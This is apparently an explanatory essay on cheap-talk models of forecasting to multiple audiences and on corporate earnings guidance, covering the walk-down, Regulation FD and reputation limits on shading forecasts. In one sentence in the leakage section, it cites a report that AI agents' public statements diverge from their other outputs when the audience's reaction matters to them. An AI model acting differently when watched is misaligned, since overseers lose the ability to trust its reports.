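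The director agrees with the board about the warehouse but wants the fund to invest 0.16 more than it would choose. In private, she can tell the board exactly what p is. In public, her average gap with the two audiences is 0.08, so she has only three credible messages, which divide the range of p at 0.01 and 0.35. The board hears the same message whether the chance of an on-time launch is 0.40 or 0.95, and leases 67 per cent of the warehouse in both cases. Its loss rises from zero in private to 0.026 in public.

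The fund is better off when the forecast is public. In private, the director would give it only two ranges, and its loss would be 0.046. In public, its loss is 0.026, the same as the board's. Addressing both audiences at once makes the director more honest with the fund but vaguer with the board than she would be with each alone.

When the gaps are 0 and 0.6, the average is 0.3, so a public forecast conveys nothing to anyone. The fund loses nothing, because it couldn't have believed the director in private either. But the board, which would have learned p exactly from a private forecast, now learns nothing because the fund is also in the audience.

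| Gaps | Decision-maker's loss, private | Decision-maker's loss, public | Outside audience's loss, private | Outside audience's loss, public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.16 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| 0 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

(The first row treats the fund as the decision-maker and the union as the outside audience.)

These figures assume that the director cares equally about both audiences. If she gives the fund only a tenth of the weight, an outside gap of 0.6 becomes an effective gap of 0.06, and the board's loss from a public forecast is 0.019 rather than 0.083. So the board needs to know both how far the director disagrees with the fund and how much she cares about the fund's decision. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008), an earlier version of the same work, extends the weighted average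 to any number of audiences.

### When private talk works and public talk fails

In both of these models, a forecaster who can tell each audience something in private can also tell them something in public. If two gaps are both smaller than 0.25, so is their average. But McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, shows that a forecaster who can inform each audience privately may be unable to inform them publicly in the Farrell-Gibbons model with three possible truths instead of two.

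McLean imagines an organiser looking for two sponsors who share a general aim but disagree sharply about how to achieve it. One example in the thesis is homelessness in Budapest, where people debated whether to ban homeless people from the inner city, send them to shelters, or offer them job training. Suppose the organiser already knows which project it will run. The following numbers fit McLean's conditions and show the organiser's gain when a sponsor prepares for the right project. If a sponsor prepares for the wrong one, the organiser gets zero.

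| Project | Sponsor Q | Sponsor R | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| Shelters | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Job training | −15 | 10 | −5 |

In private, the organiser can tell Q the truth when the project is the ban and stay vague otherwise, in which case Q assumes the project is the shelters. That assumption suits the organiser, which gains 5 if Q is right and avoids losing 15 if the project is job training. The organiser can do the same with R, naming job training when that is the project and staying vague otherwise, so each sponsor learns something true.

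In public, the organiser would gain 10 from Q but lose 15 from R by naming the ban, so it would rather hide it, and the same applies to job training. Suppose the organiser instead says only whether the project is the shelters, and both sponsors would take a "no" to mean job training. When the project really is job training, the organiser would get −5 by telling the truth and zero by falsely saying it's the shelters. The sponsors know this, so they can't believe a claim that it's the shelters either, and the organiser has nothing credible left to say. McLean calls this mutual subversion.

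Averaging can't produce this result because it puts everyone's wishes on a single scale, where the forecaster wants a bit more from one audience and a bit less from another. The sponsors instead differ over which project they would be glad to hear about. The same can happen with company forecasts. One customer may hope that a company will drop an old product while another hopes the company will keep it, and the company may be able to give each of them some honest news in private but none in public. Goltsman and Pavlov mention research finding that mutual subversion can also occur when the sender can prove some of its statements.

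### One public forecast or a separate private one?

If the finance director shares the board's interests but not the fund's, the board should ask her for a private forecast. If she wants to mislead two audiences in opposite directions, both should want her to make the forecast public.

The director's preference may differ from the board's. As with a single audience, her expected loss is the audience's plus the square of the gap, so she prefers the arrangement with the smaller total loss for the two audiences. With gaps of 0 and 0.16, the total is 0.046 in private and 0.053 in public, so she and the board both prefer private forecasts. With gaps of 0 and 0.25, the total is 0.083 in private and 0.073 in public, so she prefers to publish a single forecast, which would raise the board's loss from 0 to 0.036. A decision-maker who needs an accurate figure therefore has reason not to let the forecaster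 choose between private and public forecasts.

A forecaster can also combine public and private forecasts. Goltsman and Pavlov give an example that corresponds to gaps of 0 and 0.25 in the director's case. She publicly announces whether p is below or above 0.27. If it is below, she then tells the board the exact figure in private. If it is above, she tells the board nothing more. The board's loss is 0.033 and the fund's is 0.034, both slightly lower than with a public forecast alone.

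She tells the board nothing more after saying "high", even though she has no reason to mislead it. If she always told the board the exact figure, her public statement would affect only the fund, and she would say "high" every time. The fund believes "high" only because saying it falsely would leave the board badly informed too. The arrangement is fragile, because once she has said "high", she and the board would both gain if she privately told it the exact figure.

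A private meeting can inform people who are not in it. Goltsman and Pavlov describe a firm that meets its lender only when business is either very good or very bad, and tells the lender which it is. Shareholders can see that a meeting is taking place but not what the firm says there. In this example, both audiences have a gap of 0.25, so ordinary public or private talk would convey nothing, but this arrangement reduces the firm's expected loss from 0.292 to 0.266.

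Private talk is less useful when the audiences vote on a joint decision. In *Going Public*, Du, Li and Xu (2026) study a chairperson who proposes a project and needs a certain number of votes. If she wants the project to pass, she will send each voter whatever message makes him most likely to vote for it. The voters therefore learn nothing from her private messages except that she has proposed the project, and she can do at least as well by speaking in public.

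#### If the private forecast leaks

All of this assumes that the fund never sees what the director tells the board. Suppose that it sees the private forecast with probability r before it invests. The director then has to write for the board with a weight of 1 and for the fund with a weight of r, which gives an effective gap of

r b₂ / (1 + r)

when she agrees with the board. With an outside gap of 0.6 and a one in ten chance of a leak, the effective gap is about 0.055. The board then gets three ranges instead of an exact figure, and its loss rises from zero to 0.017, which is a fifth of what it would lose with no forecast at all. If the chance of a leak is above about 71 per cent, the private forecast becomes as useless as a public one. The damage doesn't depend on a leak actually happening, since the director is already vaguer because one might.

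Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, show how much a single leaked message can reduce the payoff of a sender who tailors its messages. The sender commits to a rule in advance, so this isn't cheap talk. In their example, a seller sends personal recommendations to three buyers, one easy to persuade, one cautious and one very sceptical. If the product is good, the seller tells all three to buy. If it is bad, the seller still tells the easy buyer to buy every time and the cautious one half the time, but the sceptic only one time in a thousand. This earns the seller about 0.9 on average when the product is bad. But the seller sends "don't buy" messages only about bad products, so if the sceptic shows hers to the others, they know the product is bad, and the seller's average payoff drops to about 0.002. The seller can raise it to about 0.22 by sometimes sending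 "don't buy" messages about good products too, so that one leaked message no longer proves the product is bad.

The fund may not need to see the private forecast if it can watch what the board does. Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, point out that someone who has received a secret message can reveal that they received it by acting on it. If the public letter is optimistic and the board then leases very little warehouse space, investors can guess what the director told the board. To keep the secret, the board would have to ignore some of the forecast it asked for.

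If the fund can compare the two forecasts only after it has invested, the comparison can't change the investment, and the director still has no reason to slant what she tells the board. She may have a reason to be more careful in public if someone will hold her to account for the difference. Such comparisons are also possible with AI systems. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) reports that AI agents' public statements can diverge from their other outputs when the audience's reaction has consequences for the agents.

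### Testing two audiences in the laboratory

Battaglini and Makarov recruited 48 Princeton students to play the Farrell-Gibbons game for money. In each round a computer tossed a fair coin, and only the sender saw the result. The sender then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not, and each listener chose an action. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which both listeners got the same message. Partners and roles changed every round. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so the researchers could see how the extra listener changed play.

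The theory predicts that if honesty isn't credible, messages will be true half the time and listeners will believe them half the time. If honesty is credible, both figures should be 100 per cent.

| Case | True messages to Q alone | True messages to R alone | True messages in public | Q believed in public | R believed in public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
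| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

Mutual discipline worked almost as well as it should in theory. Senders told the truth about half the time in private and 94 per cent of the time in public, where both listeners usually believed them. Subversion was weaker than predicted, since senders still told the truth in public 80 per cent of the time. But Q believed 97 per cent of messages in private and only 22 per cent in public, even though believing every public message would have made Q right four times out of five.

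R made an even bigger mistake in the game of one-sided discipline. Because the sender had a stake in being honest with Q, 92 per cent of public messages were true. R could have benefited from believing them, but believed only 17 per cent. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that R looked at its own conflict with the sender and ignored Q. Such mistakes became rarer over the 20 rounds, mostly in the games where a listener had to think about the other listener's interests. A company that publishes an honest forecast because its lenders are reading may therefore find that other readers don't believe it, at least until they learn from experience how the lenders affect what it says.

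Other experiments are less encouraging. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that speaking in public made senders more honest, but by much less than the theory predicts. Li and Peeters (2016), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, studied listeners whose decisions affect each other. In their experiment, an established firm knew the size of a market and had a reason to understate it to two firms considering entry. Its messages contained some truth, which the two firms recognized, but their entry decisions were no better than they could have been without any messages.

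## How do companies use earnings guidance to manage expectations?

Earnings guidance is a publicly traded company's own public forecast of its coming profits, usually stated as earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). Investors, lenders and rivals can compare the forecast with the result within months. FCLT (2017), a group that promotes long-term investing, distinguishes guidance from quarterly reporting, which covers past profits, and from consensus estimates, which come from outside analysts. The consensus is the average or median of forecasts by these analysts, most of whom work for brokerages and banks. Investors compare each quarter's profit with the latest consensus, so a company can look successful either by earning more or by getting analysts to expect less.

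Suppose that in January analysts expect a company to earn $1.05 a share in the quarter ending in March. In February the company issues guidance of $0.98, and the analysts cut their forecasts to match. In April it reports $1.00. Because of the guidance, the company beats the consensus forecast by two cents instead of missing it by five.

These numbers don't prove that the company misled anyone. If its managers expected $0.98 in February, the guidance was sincere and the quarter turned out slightly better than they thought. If they expected $1.00, they deliberately set the guidance two cents too low. Even then, it left analysts better informed than before, because it lowered the consensus by seven cents, from five cents too high to two cents too low.

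Lowering expectations can also hurt the share price. Pilgrim's Pride, an American chicken producer, lowered its first-quarter forecast on 3 January 2006, and its shares fell by more than 20 per cent that day. Rees and Twedt (2010) give this example in *Earnings Guidance and Beating Analysts Forecasts* and ask whether a beatable target is worth such a fall. The target is worth it only if the share price after the results is higher than it would have been if analysts had kept expecting $1.05.

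### The reward for beating the consensus

Kasznik and McNichols (2002) and Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (2002) found that investors value companies more highly when they meet or beat analysts' forecasts. Bartov, Givoly and Hayn found this premium even after allowing for the company's performance over the whole quarter, and even when analysts had lowered their forecasts late in the quarter. Skinner and Sloan (2002) found that a miss lowers the share price by more than a beat of the same size raises it, especially for fast-growing companies. A company unsure whether it will land just above or just below the consensus forecast therefore has good reason to want that forecast a cent or two lower.

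Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2007), in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World*, measured the premium for meeting or beating forecasts in 108,764 company-quarters between 1987 and mid-2006. They subtracted the whole market's return from each company's share return over about 90 days, from just after the quarter's first forecast until the day after the results, a period that includes any fall on the day of the guidance. They then compared companies whose profits differed from the first forecast by the same amount. Before the accounting scandals that began in late 2001, shares in companies that matched the final forecast or beat it by at most a cent returned 2.5 percentage points more than shares in companies that missed it. Shares in companies that beat it by more than a cent returned 7.2 points more.

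In the example, the company's profit is five cents below the first forecast with or without the guidance. But with the guidance, it beats the lowered forecast by two cents, so on these averages its shares would end the quarter about 7 per cent higher than if it had said nothing. The effect of the guidance itself is probably smaller. Companies that get analysts to lower their forecasts and then beat them may be healthier than the ones that miss, and this kind of comparison can't fully separate the effect of the guidance from the health of the company.

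### The walk-down

If companies benefit from beating the consensus, forecasts should start high and fall until companies can beat them, a pattern called the walk-down. Business Week reported in 1998 that forecasts for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, tended to start 5 to 8 per cent above actual profits, and that people on Wall Street knew this.

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, tested the idea on American companies from 1984 to 2001. They grouped analysts' forecasts by how long before the results they were made, then compared the median forecast in each group with the profit the company later reported. Throughout the period, forecasts made early in the year were too high and came down as the results approached. In the 1980s, even the last forecasts were slightly too high. In 1992–94, the median forecast fell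 below the eventual profit two months before the month of the results, and from 1995 it did so three months before. The final gap was only about a cent a share, but that can be enough for a company to beat the forecast instead of missing it.

Changes in executive pay and trading rules help explain why this happened in the 1990s. By 1994, stock options made up almost half of the pay of American chief executives. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worth more when the share price is high. Until May 1991, insiders who used an option generally had to hold the shares for six months or give up the profit, but after a rule change they could often sell at once. By 1997, 80 per cent of companies also banned insiders from trading in the weeks before results. Executives therefore sold many of their shares just after results came out, when beating the forecast would help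 them most.

Richardson and his co-authors then looked at whether insiders bought or sold shares in the 20 trading days after each of 53,653 quarterly announcements. Companies had met or beaten the final forecast in 66 per cent of the quarters when directors and officers sold more shares than they bought, and in 54 per cent of the other quarters. Companies that were about to issue new shares were also more likely to meet or beat the forecast, though this effect was smaller. A company that issued shares worth 10 per cent of its market value in the following quarter was about 3 per cent more likely to do so.

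Insiders might have sold because unexpectedly good results had pushed up the price. The researchers therefore looked only at quarters in which the first forecast had been too high, so the news over the whole quarter was bad. The final forecast had still become beatable in 27 per cent of the quarters after which insiders sold and 21 per cent of those after which they didn't, a difference that good news over the quarter can't explain. Insiders could still have decided to sell only after a narrow beat had raised the price. Richardson and colleagues also point out that nobody could observe what managers intended or what they told analysts.

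Two other studies connect the pattern more closely to the companies. Matsumoto (2002) estimated what analysts would have forecast from a company's past profits and share returns alone, and treated a forecast below that level as a sign of downward guidance. Companies were more likely to end up with beatable forecasts if large institutions owned more of their shares, particularly institutions that trade often. Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki (2006), in *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets*, studied public guidance between 1995 and 2001. Companies were more likely to issue guidance when analysts had started out too optimistic, and analysts' forecasts went from too high to too low mostly around the time the company announced its guidance.

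Analysts have reasons to lower their forecasts when a company's guidance points down. They depend on managers for information, and newspapers have reported that some companies shunned analysts who published unfavourable forecasts. Their employers may also want to earn fees by arranging the company's next share sale. Ten large brokerages paid $1.4 billion to settle with American regulators over claims that this kind of business had influenced their research. Analysts who follow the guidance also avoid the embarrassment of a forecast that turns out too high.

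### After the accounting scandals

In October 2001 the energy company Enron announced a billion-dollar charge for accounting errors and soon collapsed. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, followed with an even larger bankruptcy. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts and made knowingly certifying false ones a crime punishable by prison.

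Investors became less impressed by narrow beats. Koh and colleagues compared the years up to mid-2001 with the period from 2003 to mid-2006:

| | Before the scandals | After the scandals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premium for meeting the forecast or beating it by up to a cent | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Premium for beating it by more than a cent | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| Penalty for missing it by up to a cent | 6.0% | 3.9% |
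| Penalty for missing it by more than a cent | 5.9% | 2.7% |

(The premiums are relative to companies that missed, and the penalties are relative to companies that didn't.)

Companies also changed how they beat forecasts. Besides lowering expectations, a company can raise its reported profit through its accounting, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. Among companies that met or beat a forecast, the share that would have missed it without unusually favourable accounting fell from 47 per cent before the scandals to 43 per cent afterwards. The share of quarters in which a company beat the forecast only because analysts expected less than its past profits implied rose from 8 to 11 per cent. Managers seem to have replaced some of the accounting adjustments, which had become legally dangerous, with guidance.

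That conclusion isn't secure. The stock market bubble had burst shortly before the scandals, which may explain part of the change in the premiums, although the researchers tried to allow for this. They also mention a 2006 working paper by Bartov and Cohen, which found that managers used both methods less after Sarbanes-Oxley. Beats predicted future cash flow better after the scandals than before, so investors may have become suspicious just as beats became more informative.

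*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), a survey of finance executives, found that 78 per cent admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth profits. It also found that managers would rather change how they ran the business than adjust the accounts within the rules. A company might postpone research or advertising, for instance, to meet its earnings forecast, in which case the forecast has helped to bring about the result it predicted. FCLT objects to quarterly guidance mainly because it ties managers to short-term targets that they set themselves.

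Companies still usually beat the consensus. In the second quarter of 2025, 81 per cent of S&P 500 companies earned more than analysts expected, according to FactSet data cited in Kiplinger's *Why You Should Pay Attention to Company Guidance*. An investor quoted in the article suspects that many companies deliberately guide low. The 81 per cent figure is in line with earlier years, so one good quarter for the economy probably doesn't explain it. In a sample of American companies that issued guidance between 2001 and 2019, profits fell short of the consensus only 21 per cent of the time.

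### Why the bias changes direction

A manager may want investors to be optimistic early in the year, when the results are far off and a high forecast supports the share price, but cautious just before the results, when a high forecast makes a miss more likely. In terms of the formula for the launch forecast, q = p + k/2, the influence payoff k is positive at first and becomes negative as the results approach.

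A manager's own plans also matter. A manager who plans to sell shares after the results wants a forecast that the company can beat. But an executive about to receive stock options may prefer to release bad news first, because the share price on the grant date usually becomes the price at which the executive can buy. Aboody and Kasznik (2000) found evidence that managers time their disclosures around such grants. Other researchers have found biased forecasts around insiders' share trades and during contests in which shareholders try to replace a company's directors.

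In the 1990s companies often issued guidance on its own, shortly before the results. Now nearly 90 per cent of forecasts come out with the previous period's results, when the next results may be months away. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The association between current earnings surprises and the ex post bias*, studied 29,559 annual forecasts that 1,927 companies issued this way between 2001 and 2019. They found a different pattern from the walk-down. Companies whose latest results missed the consensus tended to forecast too high, and companies whose latest results beat it by three cents or more tended to forecast too low.

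Many companies forecast a range rather than a single figure. After a large beat, profit exceeded the top of the range in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent after a miss. After adjusting for company size, industry and other factors, the researchers found that a miss raised the forecast, relative to the profit that followed, by 0.38 per cent of the share price, and a large beat lowered it by 0.46 per cent. At the sample's average share price of about $48, those differences are roughly 18 and 22 cents a share.

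After a company misses earnings expectations, an optimistic forecast may persuade investors that the bad quarter was due to luck rather than poor management. After a company far exceeds expectations, its manager may forecast low because the board might otherwise treat the good result as normal and set next year's bonus target at that level. A low forecast encourages the board to set an easier target and prepares investors for a return to ordinary profits.

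Both effects were stronger when the forecast was made further ahead of the results. The effect of a miss was 0.42 per cent of the share price for forecasts made at least two quarters ahead, and 0.29 per cent for those made one quarter ahead. For a large beat, the effect fell from 0.53 to 0.21 per cent. A manager with only one quarter left has less room to exaggerate, because investors already know most of the year's profit.

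### What companies tell analysts in private

Until 2000, companies gave much of their guidance privately. The Wall Street Journal described in 1991 how finance chiefs hinted that analysts should raise or lower their forecasts. Versano and Trueman (2013) argue in *Expectations Management* that a manager who privately persuades an analyst to lower a forecast will want to sound more optimistic in public.

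Their model starts by explaining why rational investors would reward a beat at all. Once a company has reported its profit, an old forecast of that profit might seem useless. But suppose that profit has two parts. One part, m, reflects the quality of the company and partly carries over into the next period. The other, i, reflects temporary market conditions and disappears. Both are measured as differences from what investors originally expected. The analyst learns about market conditions during the period and revises the forecast accordingly. When the profit comes out, investors can subtract:

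m = reported profit − revised forecast.

In the example, the company reported $1.00 against a revised forecast of $0.98. Investors conclude that bad market conditions took seven cents off the original $1.05 forecast and that the company's own quality added two cents. If the analyst had stayed at $1.05, investors would have blamed the whole five-cent shortfall on the company. If half of m carries over into the next period, the lower forecast adds one cent to that period's expected profit, while the higher forecast would have taken away 2.5 cents. The company is therefore worth 3.5 cents a share more for reporting the same profit against a lower forecast.

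This also fits the finding that companies that beat forecasts go on to earn more. But it depends on reliable accounts. If ρ is the share of m that carries over, Vₘ is the variance of m and Vₑ is the variance of the errors in reported profit, a lower forecast raises the share price only when

Vₑ < ρVₘ.

If the accounts are less reliable than that, investors use the analyst's forecast mainly to work out what the company really earned. A low forecast is then bad news even if the company beats it, and the premium turns negative.

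In the next step of the model, the manager sees an imperfect estimate of the coming profit, publishes one forecast and privately gives the analyst another. Because a lower forecast from the analyst leads to a higher share price after the results, the manager biases the private forecast down. Investors can't hear the private conversation, but they know it may have happened. If they suspect that the manager persuaded the analyst to lower the forecast, they won't take the low forecast as evidence of bad market conditions, and the company will get less credit for its profit.

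The manager therefore biases the public forecast upward. An optimistic public forecast suggests that the manager was also optimistic in private, so investors are more likely to attribute the analyst's low number to the analyst's own view of the market. The public optimism serves no other purpose in the model and would disappear without private guidance. When both kinds of bias carry the same penalty for the manager, the private bias is larger because it affects the analyst directly, while the public forecast gives investors only a rough clue about what the manager told the analyst.

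As in the launch example, investors aren't fooled on average, but they can't correct exactly for the bias in each case. Here, that's because they don't know how much a particular manager stands to lose by misleading them.

In October 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) to stop companies from giving information to selected analysts before the public had it. In Versano and Trueman's model, the downward bias in private and the upward bias in public both grow with the quality of the information that the manager gives the analyst privately. The model therefore predicts that a rule restricting private conversations would reduce both biases, but it does not measure what Regulation FD did.

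Regulation FD didn't end downward guidance. Koh and colleagues accounted for the rule in their comparison and still found that companies relied more on guidance after the scandals, though they warn that public guidance may have replaced private guidance, which researchers can't see. Most of the evidence for the walk-down comes from before the rule, when a manager could lower the consensus with a few phone calls. Since then, a company has had to send much the same message to analysts, investors and everyone else. Whether this makes the company more honest depends on how its interests with each audience combine, as it did for the finance director who published a single forecast for her board and an investment fund.

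### Correction, error or strategy?

Companies might issue guidance simply to correct analysts' mistakes. *Walk Ups versus Walk Downs* (Cohen, Marcus and colleagues, 2013) examined 19,676 quarterly forecasts that American companies issued between 2001 and 2011. About 49 per cent were below the analysts' consensus and 39 per cent were above it. The paper found very little bias in either downward or upward guidance, and almost the same amount in both. If companies had routinely guided low to beat their own forecasts, the downward guidance should have been clearly too pessimistic.

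Upward guidance was less accurate, with an average squared error about three times that of downward guidance. The typical error of downward guidance also fell by more than a third between the earliest forecasts and those closest to the results, while upward guidance barely improved. Share prices respond much more to downward guidance, and the researchers think this is because it is more precise.

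This is good evidence against the idea that most guidance is deliberately understated, but a company can manage expectations without publishing biased guidance, by choosing when to correct analysts. Suppose it expects to earn $1.00 in each of two quarters, and analysts expect $1.05 in the first and $0.95 in the second. It issues honest guidance of $1.00 in the first quarter and none in the second. If it earns $1.00 in both, it meets the consensus in the first quarter and beats it by five cents in the second. Its only forecast was exactly right, yet the final consensus was too low by 2.5 cents on average. Measuring the bias of published guidance would miss this selective correction. Cohen and colleagues describe the walk-down in just these terms, as a greater willingness to correct optimistic analysts than pessimistic ones.

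An average bias near zero can also hide biases in opposite directions. If managers forecast too high after a miss and too low after a large beat, the errors will partly cancel when a researcher pools the forecasts. Baginski and colleagues found this pattern in annual forecasts and, more weakly, in quarterly ones.

The pattern could also come from honest mistakes. Imagine a company that expected to earn $4.00 last year and earned only $3.60. Its managers think the shortfall was mostly bad luck and forecast $3.90 for this year. If the problems last longer than they expected and the company earns $3.70, the forecast was 20 cents too high, but nobody meant to deceive. Managers who are surprised by a good year and expect the gains to be temporary will forecast too low for the same reason. Analysts also tend to underestimate how long surprises last, even though they don't have bonuses at the company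 to protect.

To separate error from strategy, the researchers checked whether the bias was larger where managers had more to gain from it or were less likely to be caught. After a miss, the extra optimism was 0.71 per cent of the share price at companies followed by few analysts and 0.07 per cent at companies followed by many. It was 0.47 per cent where managers had most reason to worry about their careers and roughly zero where they had least. Companies at higher risk of lawsuits showed less optimism after a miss, but no clear difference in pessimism after a large beat. This is consistent with deliberate bias, because shareholders rarely sue a company for doing better than it forecast.

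Managers also showed more of this bias than analysts did, although they usually know more about their own companies. When a company issued no forecast with its results, the analysts' bias was over 90 per cent smaller. Much of the analysts' apparent slowness to learn from surprises therefore seems to have come from trusting the company. Investors didn't notice the bias at first either, though on average the share price corrected for it within 60 days.

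None of these tests can rule out error. Managers at companies with few analysts get less feedback on their forecasts, and managers who worry about their careers may be less experienced. Poor skill alone should make forecasts too high about as often as too low, but inexperienced managers might be especially prone to thinking that surprises will pass. Baginski and his co-authors conclude only that the bias is probably partly deliberate, and say that no study of past records can establish what managers intended. As with the launch forecast, the company's internal estimate from the day it issued the guidance would be better evidence, whether it came from finance staff or an AI tool.

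## What does a forecaster lose by misleading people?

A company that slants its guidance risks its credibility, which is how far an audience changes its beliefs in response to what the company says. In the Crawford-Sobel model, the company speaks only once and has no future credibility to protect, but most real companies want investors to believe them again next quarter. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an audience that is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge them only by what the speaker does. The speaker has reason to be reliable because reliability makes it credible, but in some situations it then has reason to use that reputation to mislead the audience.

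### When honesty pays

Suppose a company issues one forecast in each period, and being believed is worth v to it every time. By shading this period's forecast it can gain an extra g. Investors catch it with probability d, and if they do, they never believe it again. The company values a dollar next period at δ dollars today (with δ between 0 and 1), a dollar in the period after that at δ², and so on. If investors catch it, it loses

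δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

The company therefore does better by being honest as long as

g ≤ dδv/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, d = 0.5 and v = 1, the risk deters a forecaster from misleading people for any gain up to 4.5, or 4.5 times the value of being believed for one period. With δ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, it deters only gains up to 0.1. A company that may run out of money within a year, or a chief executive who is about to retire, is closer to the second case. The same limit applies to a company that plans to slant every forecast until it is caught, because each extra gain comes with the same extra risk.

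A patient company can still lie when the stakes are unusually high. If a large share sale raises g to 6, shading is worth the risk even at δ = 0.9, and the company's record of honesty makes investors more likely to be misled. Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers Reputations* describes a model in which managers with a reputation for openness exploit it by delaying or withholding bad news. Its extreme example is Bernie Madoff, whose excellent reputation among investors made his fraud easier and let it grow so large.

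Stocken (2000), in *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*, studied how reputation affects a manager whose private information investors can't verify. Investors learn nothing if the manager speaks only once, but a manager who speaks repeatedly almost always tells the truth if he is patient enough, the company's accounts are useful enough for judging what he said, and investors evaluate him over a long enough period.

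The formula probably overstates the penalty, because investors may not distrust the company forever. If they start believing it again after three periods, the risk deters gains of up to only 1.2 in the first case, instead of 4.5. They have a reason to trust it again, since a company that slants its forecasts still knows more than they do. UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts’ earnings forecasts* reports that analysts who relied less on companies' guidance made less accurate forecasts.

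Investors can also punish an honest company by mistake. Suppose they wrongly condemn an honest forecaster with probability f. The limit becomes

g ≤ (d − f)δv / (1 − δ(1 − f)),

which is only 1.9 in the first case if f = 0.1. Honesty now protects the company less, and its reputation is worth less because it may lose it anyway.

### How long it takes to catch a shaded forecast

For a forecast stated as a probability, d is usually small. Suppose the company says its product has a 40 per cent chance of launching on time, but believes the chance is 30 per cent. Investors initially think it equally likely that the company is being honest or overstating the chance by 10 percentage points. If the launch is late, they should raise their probability that the company overstated the chance from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. If the launch is on time, they should lower it to 43 per cent, even though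 the company misled them.

They need a long record to do better. After n independent launches with a true chance of 0.30, the standard error of the proportion that happen on time is √(0.21/n). The gap of 0.10 equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × 0.21 / 0.10² = 84.

Investors would need 96 launches if they calculated the standard error from the stated 40 per cent instead. Even with 84 launches, the measured gap will fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. To detect the gap four times out of five, investors would need about 170 launches.

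| Stated chance, when the truth is 30% | Forecasts for a gap of two standard errors | Time needed at one forecast a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 336 | 84 years |
| 40% | 84 | 21 years |
| 50% | 21 | 5 years |
| 60% | about 10 | 2½ years |

Halving an exaggeration quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it. A small exaggeration also barely worsens the forecaster's Brier score, so neither scoring nor reputation does much to prevent it. Reputation is better at limiting large exaggerations, because investors can detect them within a few years.

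These figures hold only if the outcomes are independent. Launches at one company often depend on the same engineers, suppliers and economy, so they tend to be late together. If the correlation between each pair of outcomes is 0.1, 84 launches are only as informative as about nine independent ones, and no number of launches would be more informative than ten independent ones.

Profit forecasts are easier to check because investors can see the size of each miss as well as its direction. Suppose a company's honest forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 10 cents a share. If it shades every forecast by five cents, the average error reaches two standard errors after 16 quarters, or four years. But the example company that expected $1.00 and issued guidance of $0.98 shaded its forecast by only two cents, which would take 100 quarters to detect. The last cent or two of the walk-down is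 therefore very hard to prove from one company's record.

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's theory to speakers whose private information is unreliable. The public then has trouble distinguishing a lie from an honest mistake, so a dishonest insider can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

### Do companies shade more when it is harder to catch?

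If the risk of detection restrains companies, they should slant their forecasts more when their profits are hard to predict, because a slanted forecast then looks more like an honest error. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, tested this on 955 annual forecasts that 600 American companies issued between 1996 and 2000, on average 191 days before the financial year ended. They used signs such as disagreement among analysts, the variability of analysts' past errors and the width of the company's own forecast range to estimate how hard each company's profit was to predict.

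They then looked at two groups of companies with opposite reasons to mislead. Managers of a company in financial trouble gain from a high forecast, because predicting a recovery may help them keep their jobs. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms gain from a low forecast, because they tend to be very profitable and want to discourage new competitors.

Both groups behaved as expected. When profits were hard to predict, troubled companies made more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, relative to the profits they later reported. Companies in concentrated industries made more pessimistic forecasts than companies in less concentrated ones. The opposite biases are better evidence of shading than either would be alone, because managers of troubled companies might simply be too hopeful, but that wouldn't explain why companies in concentrated industries forecast too low.

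Investors allowed for some of this bias. Rogers and Stocken used the information available at the time to predict the bias in each forecast. When a company forecast more than analysts expected, investors responded less if the forecast was likely to be too optimistic. They seem to have made the right adjustment, because the predicted bias had no clear relation to the share price over the next 30 trading days.

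Forecasts below the consensus were about as biased as those above it. They exceeded the eventual profit by an average of 1.8 per cent of the share price, compared with 1.5 per cent for those above, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet investors at first accepted the bad news as accurate, and share prices fell further only over the following weeks at companies whose forecasts had been predictably too optimistic. A company could therefore admit that profits would disappoint, understate by how much, and delay part of the fall in its share price. Stocken suggested to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that investors may assume managers who announce bad news are telling the truth.

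Many of these companies had little forecasting record for investors to judge. 62 per cent of the sample issued an annual forecast in only one of the five years. A company's previous forecast error also didn't reliably predict its next one, though Rogers and Stocken had no earlier forecast for more than a third of the observations.

### What a bad record costs

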